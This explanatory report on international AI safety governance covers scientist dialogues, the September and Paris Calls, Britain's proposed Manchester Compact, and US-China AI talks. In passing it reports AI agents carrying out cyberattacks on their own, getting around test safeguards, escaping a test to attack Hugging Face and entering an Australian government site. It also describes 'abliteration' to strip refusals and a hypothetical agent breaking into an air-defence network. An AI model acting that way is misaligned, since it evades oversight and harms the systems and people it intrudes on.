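| Venice, September 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined on the second day | AI safety is a "global public good" that needs emergency plans, safety assurances and research on verification |
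| Shanghai, July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Russell, Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Hadfield; Bengio took part remotely | Some systems already undermine human control, so developers should prove safety and states should agree on verifiable red lines |

Bengio's remote participation comes from 古雨 (2025), in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a Chinese news report.

The Beijing statement was the most specific. Its signatories wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, or deceive their creators. They also wanted to prohibit systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Two years later, OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack by themselves. Developers have also come close to building systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Amodei's waiting period would slow this process, which the Beijing signatories wanted to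 ban.

The scientists turned to enforcement in Venice. Their statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross such lines. States could refuse market access to developers that did not comply, and a coalition of large markets could apply this kind of pressure. The Berggruen Institute, a philanthropic think tank, co-hosted the meeting and brought the scientists together with policymakers, but no government adopted the statement there.

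### Have the dialogues changed official texts?

The scientists had access to officials. After the Beijing meeting they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers say the officials were enthusiastic, but the organisers have an interest in saying so. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) records that the city's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, met Hinton and other experts in July 2025. Chen encouraged them to work together through the city's annual AI conference, as a host would be expected to do.

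A direct effect in Shanghai is unlikely, because China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the conference on 26 July 2025, one day after the scientists' meeting ended. *Special Edition*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, describes detailed safety proposals in the plan, but officials could hardly have taken them from a statement that was at most a few days old. The newsletter also reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned of losing control through recursive self-improvement. Such briefings give Chinese scientists a more direct route to their leaders than international dialogues do.

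The case for influence is stronger for the Beijing statement, because the Seoul promise of shared risk thresholds came two months after it. But Britain had already been asking developers about such thresholds before the Bletchley summit, and China did not sign the Seoul promise.

The signatories may instead have had influence through their jobs. They include an OECD official, the chair of the European committee that drafts technical standards for AI, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who heads Singapore's AI safety institute. People in such positions can bring an idea from a dialogue into an official text without crediting the dialogue. Zhang Peng, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also signed the Beijing statement. Zhipu joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but did not publish the safety framework it had promised.

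Scientists have had a clearer effect where governments gave them a formal task, as the countries at Bletchley did with the International AI Safety Report. Those governments wanted the evidence before they knew what it would show, whereas participants in the dialogues have to persuade governments to read their statements.

### Campaigns aimed at governments

The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the scientists' idea to the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, and on ways to enforce those limits. The campaign's examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. Bengio, Hinton and Robinson signed, as did some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

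By early December 2026, governments had not reached a binding agreement of that kind. Bengio and Maria Ressa, who announced the call at the UN, now lead the UN's Scientific Panel. This gives them a better platform but no mandate to propose bans.

Campaigners can also take part in official consultations. Before the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Most groups of contributors ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building (help with skills and computing power) first. Governments also hold the votes, which may explain why the UN's texts give so much space to development.

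AI Safety Connect, Nicolas Miailhe's platform, holds meetings alongside the AI summits and the UN General Assembly. One of its New Delhi sessions, on 20 February 2026, covered international safety coordination, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The seven pillars of the declaration that governments endorsed at the summit there do not mention safety.

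The largest campaign by AI workers was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

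The letter's signatories wanted Washington to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The tools would be ready in case a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This request was more cautious than some headlines suggested when they described the letter as a call for a slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

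Trump rejected a slowdown in September, after Amodei's first essay had taken up the letter's theme. According to Sinha, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever won AI would win. China's state-run Global Times also criticised Amodei's plan, calling it an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", Alberto reports.

The US government did accept one part of the plan in a weaker form. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. He may have influenced it, since it appeared 17 days after his essay and his company signed it, but OpenAI had also promised to admit evaluators by then.

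British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis about the risks and what governments should do, IBTimes UK reports. Burnham's proposals for the G20 include incident reporting and independent assessment, both of which Amodei supports. Britain has promoted outside testing since 2023, though, so the conversations may have confirmed its policy more than changed it. Several companies also signed the Paris Call in November, but their signatures show only that they could accept the final wording.

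## What did coalitions of middle powers propose in 2026?

Middle powers made three proposals for controlling frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Finland and Norway launched the September Call at the UN. France brought leaders and company heads together for the Paris Call on 9 November, and three weeks later Britain said it would seek a Manchester Compact through the G20. The first two are finished texts that other governments can still join. The Compact has four principles and a target date, but no text yet.

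### The September Call

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched the September Call on 21 September, while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is about a page long. As a reason to act, it cites recent incidents in which AI systems got around the safeguards on their tests and broke into real computer systems. The signatories want AI to stay under human control, but they don't want stricter oversight to widen the gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that don't.

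They ask three groups for different things:

- Companies should write transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
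- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The Call describes testing as "mandatory" but doesn't specify who would enforce it. The signatories address the request to companies and do not ask governments to pass testing laws. A company that requires tests only under its own policy can change that policy. In the EU, the AI Act already requires most of what the Call requests for the most capable models on the market. Most other signatories would need new laws to make the request binding.

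The institution is the most ambitious and least developed idea. For example, its members might agree on a threshold for hacking ability, such as taking over a simulated company network without human help. If a new model reached that threshold, the institution would check the result and convene the member states, which could agree on extra safeguards. The Call doesn't specify who would set the threshold, who would have to report the result, or whether the developer would have to wait while governments talked. The proposal still addresses a gap left by the Seoul promise of shared thresholds.

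The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, although several company heads had called for one earlier that month. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, explained his support in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. He said Singapore wants to use AI to benefit its people, but the risks cross borders, so safeguards require international cooperation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the Call the day it launched.

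### How many countries signed, and did France?

Twenty countries and the European Commission signed the September Call at its launch. The official list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

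News reports gave slightly different totals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission, probably by counting Finland twice. The Straits Times counted Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries, which matches the official list.

France is not on the list. Stanciuc, writing after the Dutch government republished the Call on 22 September, also lists France as absent, along with Britain, China, India, Japan and the United States. The confusion may come from the Paris Call, which France and others signed and which cites the September Call as part of its groundwork. The September list remains open, so it may grow.

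Among the signatories, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have joined the American-led Pax Silica, Kenya and South Africa signed the founding agreement of China's WAICO, and Kazakhstan signed both. A government's choice of chip supplier evidently did not determine whether it could support independent testing.

### What does the Paris Call commit its signatories to?

Emmanuel Macron held the Paris meeting largely by video, with about 50 participants, to follow up on the G7's lunch with AI companies in Evian. According to ABC Color, the French presidency called the resulting declaration the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response. Companies had made joint safety promises in Seoul in 2024, but in Paris companies and heads of government signed the same text.

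Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out the commitments under three headings.

The first is evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing work such as the evaluation network's. They will focus on hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format. For example, if two institutes report how they instructed a model and how many attempts they allowed, a third country can tell whether their scores are comparable.

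The second is responsibility. The signatories promise strict compliance, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little where a government has no such standards. The governments also recognise that their laws need to make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. At present, if a developer's agent shut down the systems of a hospital in another country, the hospital might struggle to get compensation.

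Developers also agree to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test. But the words "within their control" limit the shutdown commitment, since a developer cannot switch off a model that someone else has downloaded or stolen.

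The Paris Call is weaker than the September Call on independent evaluation. The September signatories wanted mandatory testing before release. In Paris, developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice. A company that already invites evaluators on its own terms could carry on as before. Much of the difference probably arose because only governments had to approve the September text, while the Paris text also needed approval from the companies it covered.

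Developers are similarly cautious in how they address open-weight models. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which alters a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They agree that someone should address it while preserving the benefits of open models, but do not say how.

The third heading covers incidents and warnings. The signatories see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in quickly sharing information about serious hacking and loss-of-control cases. They will also explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. This promise is one of the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether a government has opened such a channel.

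The declaration contains no timetable or penalties, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement had neither. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power.

The Élysée's version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website leaves that word out.

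### Who attended in Paris, and who signed?

The leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone joined Macron, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD. According to *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, no EU officials were on the list of participants. The omission was odd because the meeting was about common evaluation rules, which the EU already has.

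The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Al Bayan reports the same six, but the Dutch government's list also includes Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

The nine countries on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders attended, so someone may have mistaken the attendance list for the list of signatories. Only the six are on both lists, but the other three could also have signed late, because the declaration stayed open. Libnanews reported what Britain and Japan said after the meeting but mentioned no signature by either. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Bessent's presence did not commit the United States, which signed neither declaration.

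Canada's list also has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are not on it, nor is any Chinese developer. The remaining four signatories are from civil society and include Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero and Nicolas Miailhe's AI Safety Connect.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, set out his plan on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He wants G20 leaders to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* gives its four principles:

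- Humans keep control. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham based his case on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which he quoted to MPs. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. The institute considered it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. It also said it had "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be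 adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Burnham had at least partly prompted the letter. Politico reported that he had asked the institute to set out its strongest concerns in time for the hearing, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of the report. The institute's warning still carries weight because its staff test the models themselves, but Burnham had asked for its strongest concerns rather than a balanced assessment. Politico's source said that a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before had convinced Burnham that the danger was serious. He told MPs that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible.

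Burnham said he would open up the British institute's expertise to other countries. Few governments can test a frontier model themselves, so this would partly meet the September Call's aim of giving every region access to trusted evaluation.

### From Miami to Manchester

The institute's first task is to publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami. Downing Street has not described their contents in detail. A useful standard might resolve the differences in testing methods that produced conflicting scores in the evaluation network's first joint exercise.

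As of 4 December 2026, the G20 summit in Miami had not yet taken place, so there was no summit statement on AI. Burnham was due to take over the G20 presidency from Donald Trump there later that month. Politico reported that officials expected the war in Ukraine to dominate the summit, with no separate session on AI. They planned to promote the four principles in private conversations but hoped Burnham would have a chance to speak about AI in public.

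The sherpas, the officials who negotiate for G20 leaders, would then do the detailed work. Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, told Politico that the sherpas' first meetings, in December or January, and another in March usually shape what leaders will try to agree. Britain therefore has only a few months to make its four principles specific enough to negotiate. The leaders are due to meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027.

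Burnham has said that the world cannot wait that long. IBTimes UK reports that he wants international work to begin immediately, with agreement reached at the summit. If the danger is as close as he says, the standards would need to be in use well before leaders sign anything.

### How do the three compare?

| | September Call | Paris Call | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 20 countries and the European Commission | Six countries on both official lists; ten companies and four civil society signatories on Canada's | None yet; Britain wants the whole G20 |
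| Main demands | Mandatory testing, independent evaluation, shared incident reports, a possible new institution | Common evaluation framework, incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms, clear liability | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, public benefit |
| Verification | The new institution would make it possible | Outside evaluation where appropriate; publication of findings that are not sensitive | Independent experts would check developers; no method yet |
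| Deadline | None | None | Agreement by 27–28 November 2027 |
| Legal force | None | None | None yet; a G20 declaration would not bind members |

All three proposals include independent evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents, so a government that supports one could support the others on these points without changing its policy. All three also aim to widen the benefits of AI, which helps attract countries without a frontier developer.

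The three proposals differ most on who checks whom. Under Burnham's proposal, independent experts would check companies. The institution in the September Call could also help states check one another, which matters if a government secretly helps its developers break an agreement. The Paris Call's signatories promise outside evaluation of models but set up no way to check whether governments keep their promises. Only the Paris Call addresses liability, and only the September Call would have states meet when a model crosses a threshold.

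Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both finished declarations. France is the only government confirmed to have signed in Paris that had not already signed in September, so the second declaration added companies as signatories but hardly any new governments.

Britain needs a much wider group, because the G20 works by consensus and any member could block the Compact. Five of the G20's 19 countries (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey) signed the September Call, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. France signed only the Paris Call. Counting Britain, seven of the 19 have publicly supported a proposal of this kind, and Japan would be an eighth if the Dutch list is right. The rest include Brazil, India, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia, as well as the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

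### Why did Britain stay out of the September Call?

The British government gave no official reason for not signing the Call. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, gave a partial explanation in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. He said ministers want to stay aligned with the United States because Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models. Jones still thought Britain should sign. He called the signatories its natural allies and suggested that Britain offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the Call.

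Burnham also wanted to be a broker, but from outside the coalition. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that Britain's technical expertise and its ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker". Burnham was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and wanted to assure him that Britain would take a balanced approach. If he had just signed a call for mandatory testing and a new international institution, Trump might have seen him as a campaigner for one side.

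The four principles that Burnham announced in November are consistent with this reading. They overlap heavily with the September Call but leave out mandatory testing before release and the international institution, probably the two demands that the US government would find hardest to accept.

Keeping in step with the United States did not protect Britain's access to new AI models for long. The same week, it became public that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Trump also dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Signing might have made matters worse, but the episode weakens the argument that Britain gained much by not signing.

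Britain has meanwhile worked with the signatories on many of the same issues. In October it renewed a partnership with Canada, under which the two governments will develop compatible security standards, share more information and consider coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. A broker can do this work without endorsing a declaration. The partnership also gives Britain something to present to the G20 that another government already accepts.

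### Can a detailed agreement follow?

Some people close to the British plan think it was rushed. One person familiar with the preparations told Politico that Burnham's team was still working on the four principles the weekend before the hearing. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. An unnamed Labour MP called Britain's approach a mess and said neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted from the G20.

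The lack of detail may partly reflect disagreement within the British government. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. Other governments will want to know whether Britain would write into its own law what it is asking them to accept.

According to Politico, some officials envision the compact in two stages. In the first, countries would support technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. Many of these are already in development, but Andrew Strait, who led work on societal resilience at the institute until August, said that fully developed standards would take years. In the second stage, governments would negotiate a formal global agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably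 resist.

The first stage also risks repeating what companies have already promised. On 4 December, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles". The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted them after King Charles invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland. The principles are separate from the Compact. The talks took about two months, so Britain has little trouble getting companies to sign general principles. Agreement on who may test a model, and what happens if it fails, would be a better sign of progress.

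Politico compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. At the G20's London summit in April 2009, leaders turned an existing forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which helps coordinate standards that countries then apply through their own laws. This is an attractive model for AI because it produced lasting cooperation without a treaty. But in 2009 a banking crisis had already damaged most large economies, and the American government wanted tighter financial rules. The American government opposes global rules on AI, and AI incidents so far have done much less harm than that crisis did.

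*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a Chatham House article, argues that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the United States and China on board. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico about a possible alternative, something close to a "coalition of the willing", in which governments that agree go ahead without the others. Politico notes that a coalition of that name has spent almost two years planning security arrangements for Ukraine that do not yet exist. If the G20 fails to agree, a smaller group could still sign a text in Manchester. Unless that text contained firmer commitments on testing, it would be much like the Paris Call, but with more signatories.

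## How do these forums fit alongside the talks between Washington and Beijing?

Britain hopes to bring both the United States and China into the Manchester Compact, but the two governments already hold talks on AI that no other country attends. Those talks began in Geneva in 2024 and stalled after one round. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived them in 2026, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Wider forums can host these talks or give them useful material. But a government that dislikes a common rule can also bypass the forums and offer to deal directly with its rival.

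### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

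The leaders made more progress on the narrower subject of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Both governments included the point in their own accounts of the meeting. But they did not agree on a way to verify it, and the wording does not rule out AI systems that advise a commander. A general with five minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would still formally make the decision.

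### The agreement in Washington, September 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Its most concrete results were economic, including a Board of Trade to manage commerce in non-sensitive goods. AI became more prominent in September. Teams led by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed it during trade talks in New York on the 20th, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

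Xi arrived in Washington later that week. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange would take place by November, and the two countries would also set up a communication channel for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not mean a system that outperforms every human here.

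China described the outcome differently. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", the name China had used for the Geneva talks. Beijing therefore appears to regard the dialogue as a resumption of those talks, while the White House presents it as new.

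The two governments also disagree about how the talks relate to other countries and institutions. Guo described the talks as an important step towards AI that benefits all countries, and said the UN should have a central role in governing the technology. Trump had agreed to discuss AI's dangers, but he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead had no reason to open up its technology to its rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

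### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. The Chinese account of the meeting was general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. In Beijing's version, both sides also promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

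Trump gave the American account the next day, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific in a television interview quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

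The difference between Bessent's two versions matters because an AI-guided drone's choice of target is a military decision, but a single strike may not count as a major operation. Either version would go well beyond the Lima pledge, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it, since Xi could equally have meant civilian systems. Until Beijing accepts the military commitment in its own words, other governments should treat it as an American description of the talks.

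The plan for an incident channel has become vaguer since September, when the White House said the two countries had agreed to establish one. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that they have since agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but its scope and operation remain unclear. The Korea Times interpreted the promised November exchange on AI as the leaders' own meeting. If so, AI had to share about an hour with trade, Iran and Taiwan.

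A slow start is not unusual for these two governments. The Board of Trade, which they agreed to in May, first met on 13 November. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turned into working arrangements. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, is more sceptical, arguing in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

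### What does the bilateral channel cover?

In a speech before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the dialogue, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. The two governments would compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, keep the technology under human control, and notify each other of serious incidents. The Express Tribune reports that he has also suggested they could later agree on how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

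An incident channel could keep an AI accident from starting a military conflict. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese air-defence network. Chinese officers would see an intrusion from the United States and might reasonably suspect an attack. A quick message from Washington, with enough technical detail for them to verify it, could stop them from retaliating.

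Berkowitz points out that the two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident or how much they would have to disclose. July's attack on Hugging Face was serious, but the victim was an American company and there was no sign of a threat to China, so Washington would not have had to report it under a narrow definition. A broad definition would have given Beijing early warning of a kind of failure that could also happen in a Chinese laboratory.

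The arrangement also leaves out third countries. As Bessent described it, the two governments would notify each other, but neither has promised to warn another country whose systems are affected. For example, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June, a message from the United States to China would not have helped the Australian government.

| Question | US–China talks | Wider forums |
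|---|---|---|
| Who receives a warning? | The other government | The September and Paris Calls propose sharing incident reports more widely |
| Must developers report incidents? | Not part of the announced terms | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |
| Who compares testing methods? | The two governments plan to | The evaluation network, without China |
| Who can stop a dangerous model? | Neither government has accepted a joint limit | The European Commission can restrict models on the EU market |
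| Do they deal with access to chips? | The two leaders disagree, and Washington sets its own export rules | Pax Silica promotes supply among its members |

The channel could still help a third country indirectly. If Washington and Beijing require their developers to report incidents quickly so that the two governments have information to share with each other, both will know more and could warn other countries. But they might prefer to keep an embarrassing failure between themselves.

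### Can other forums supply shared facts and wording?

The Lima pledge had a precursor in a wider forum. At the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States submitted a paper promising to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle in Lima two years later. The Americans came to Lima with a commitment they had already made publicly with two allies, though this doesn't prove that the Chinese negotiators drew on the paper.

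The dangers on Bessent's list also closely resemble those in the Bletchley Declaration, but here the case for influence is weaker. After the attack on Hugging Face, any official would have put runaway agents on the agenda, even without reading a declaration from three years earlier.

A definition of an AI incident is probably the most useful thing a forum could now provide. The OECD's 2024 definition covers events in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights. But China, unlike the United States, does not belong to the OECD, and the definition is too broad for an emergency channel, since it could include a hiring program that discriminates against women. The Paris Call's signatories want to agree on how to classify incidents. If they produced a scale of severity, Washington and Beijing could agree to contact each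 other about any incident at its top level, without signing the Call.

Supplying the two governments with shared facts has become harder since Washington declined to back the second International AI Safety Report and voted against the membership of the UN's Scientific Panel. American negotiators can still read the report and the panel's work, but they no longer have a neutral starting point that they and their Chinese counterparts have both accepted in advance.

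### Who hosts, and who brokers?

APEC has repeatedly given American and Chinese leaders an occasion to talk about AI. Biden and Xi met during APEC week in California in 2023 and at the APEC summit in Lima in 2024. Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen also coincided with APEC, and they were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. A leader already travelling to a summit can meet a rival without the preparation or political risk of a state visit.

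Other countries deserve limited credit for these meetings. The United States hosted APEC in 2023 and China hosted it in 2026, so only one of the three meetings, in Lima, took place in a third country. Switzerland provided the venue for the officials' talks in Geneva. Neither Peru nor Switzerland needed to shape the content, and a host that tried to might have made the meeting harder to arrange.

Some observers have compared the AI incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, Berkowitz notes. That hotline also began alongside a larger forum. American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement in Geneva in June 1963, while both countries were taking part in an 18-nation disarmament committee there. The other members did not write the agreement, but the committee gave the two delegations a reason to keep meeting in the year of mistrust after the Cuban missile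 crisis.

Brokering is more demanding than hosting, because a broker carries proposals between the two sides or drafts a compromise. Pakistan acted as a broker in 1971, when the United States and China had no diplomatic relations. It passed messages between them and helped Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, travel secretly to Beijing.

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Bessent negotiated directly with Chinese officials on the incident channel, so the two governments have little need for an intermediary. Andy Burnham's hope that Britain can be an "honest broker" is more plausible for technical work, where the direct talks have produced least. Britain's AI Security Institute could, for example, draft a test that both countries might use to judge whether an agent can break into a network. The institute depends on American developers for access to their models,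 and China would want to know how close that relationship is. Singapore, which has already brought researchers from both countries together, might be easier for Beijing to accept.

### Can a promise between two countries spread?

Other countries have adopted a statement from US-Soviet nuclear diplomacy. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted the sentence in a joint statement in January 2022. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated it in a three-way declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

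After Lima, every recognised nuclear power except Russia had made a version of the pledge on AI and nuclear weapons. A joint statement by all five would be a natural next step. They would give up little by making one, since none would have to reveal how its command systems work.

Duties to warn other countries took longer to spread, and did so only after an accident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents that could create a risk of war, but made no such promise to other countries. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, Moscow did not at first tell its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify any state that a nuclear accident may physically affect, either directly or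 through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Something similar could happen with AI incidents. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a form, a contact point and a time limit for warning each other, other governments could copy the arrangement, perhaps through the UN or the G20. There is currently too little detail to copy. Other governments could instead write a wider arrangement first and design it so that the United States and China can join later.

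### The worked example: 9–20 November 2026

In less than two weeks, American officials dealt with AI safety in a coalition of middle powers, in direct talks with China and at a regional summit. Bessent joined the Paris meeting on 9 November, but the United States did not sign the Call. The next day, in New York, he described the US-China dialogue as a way to protect against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings.

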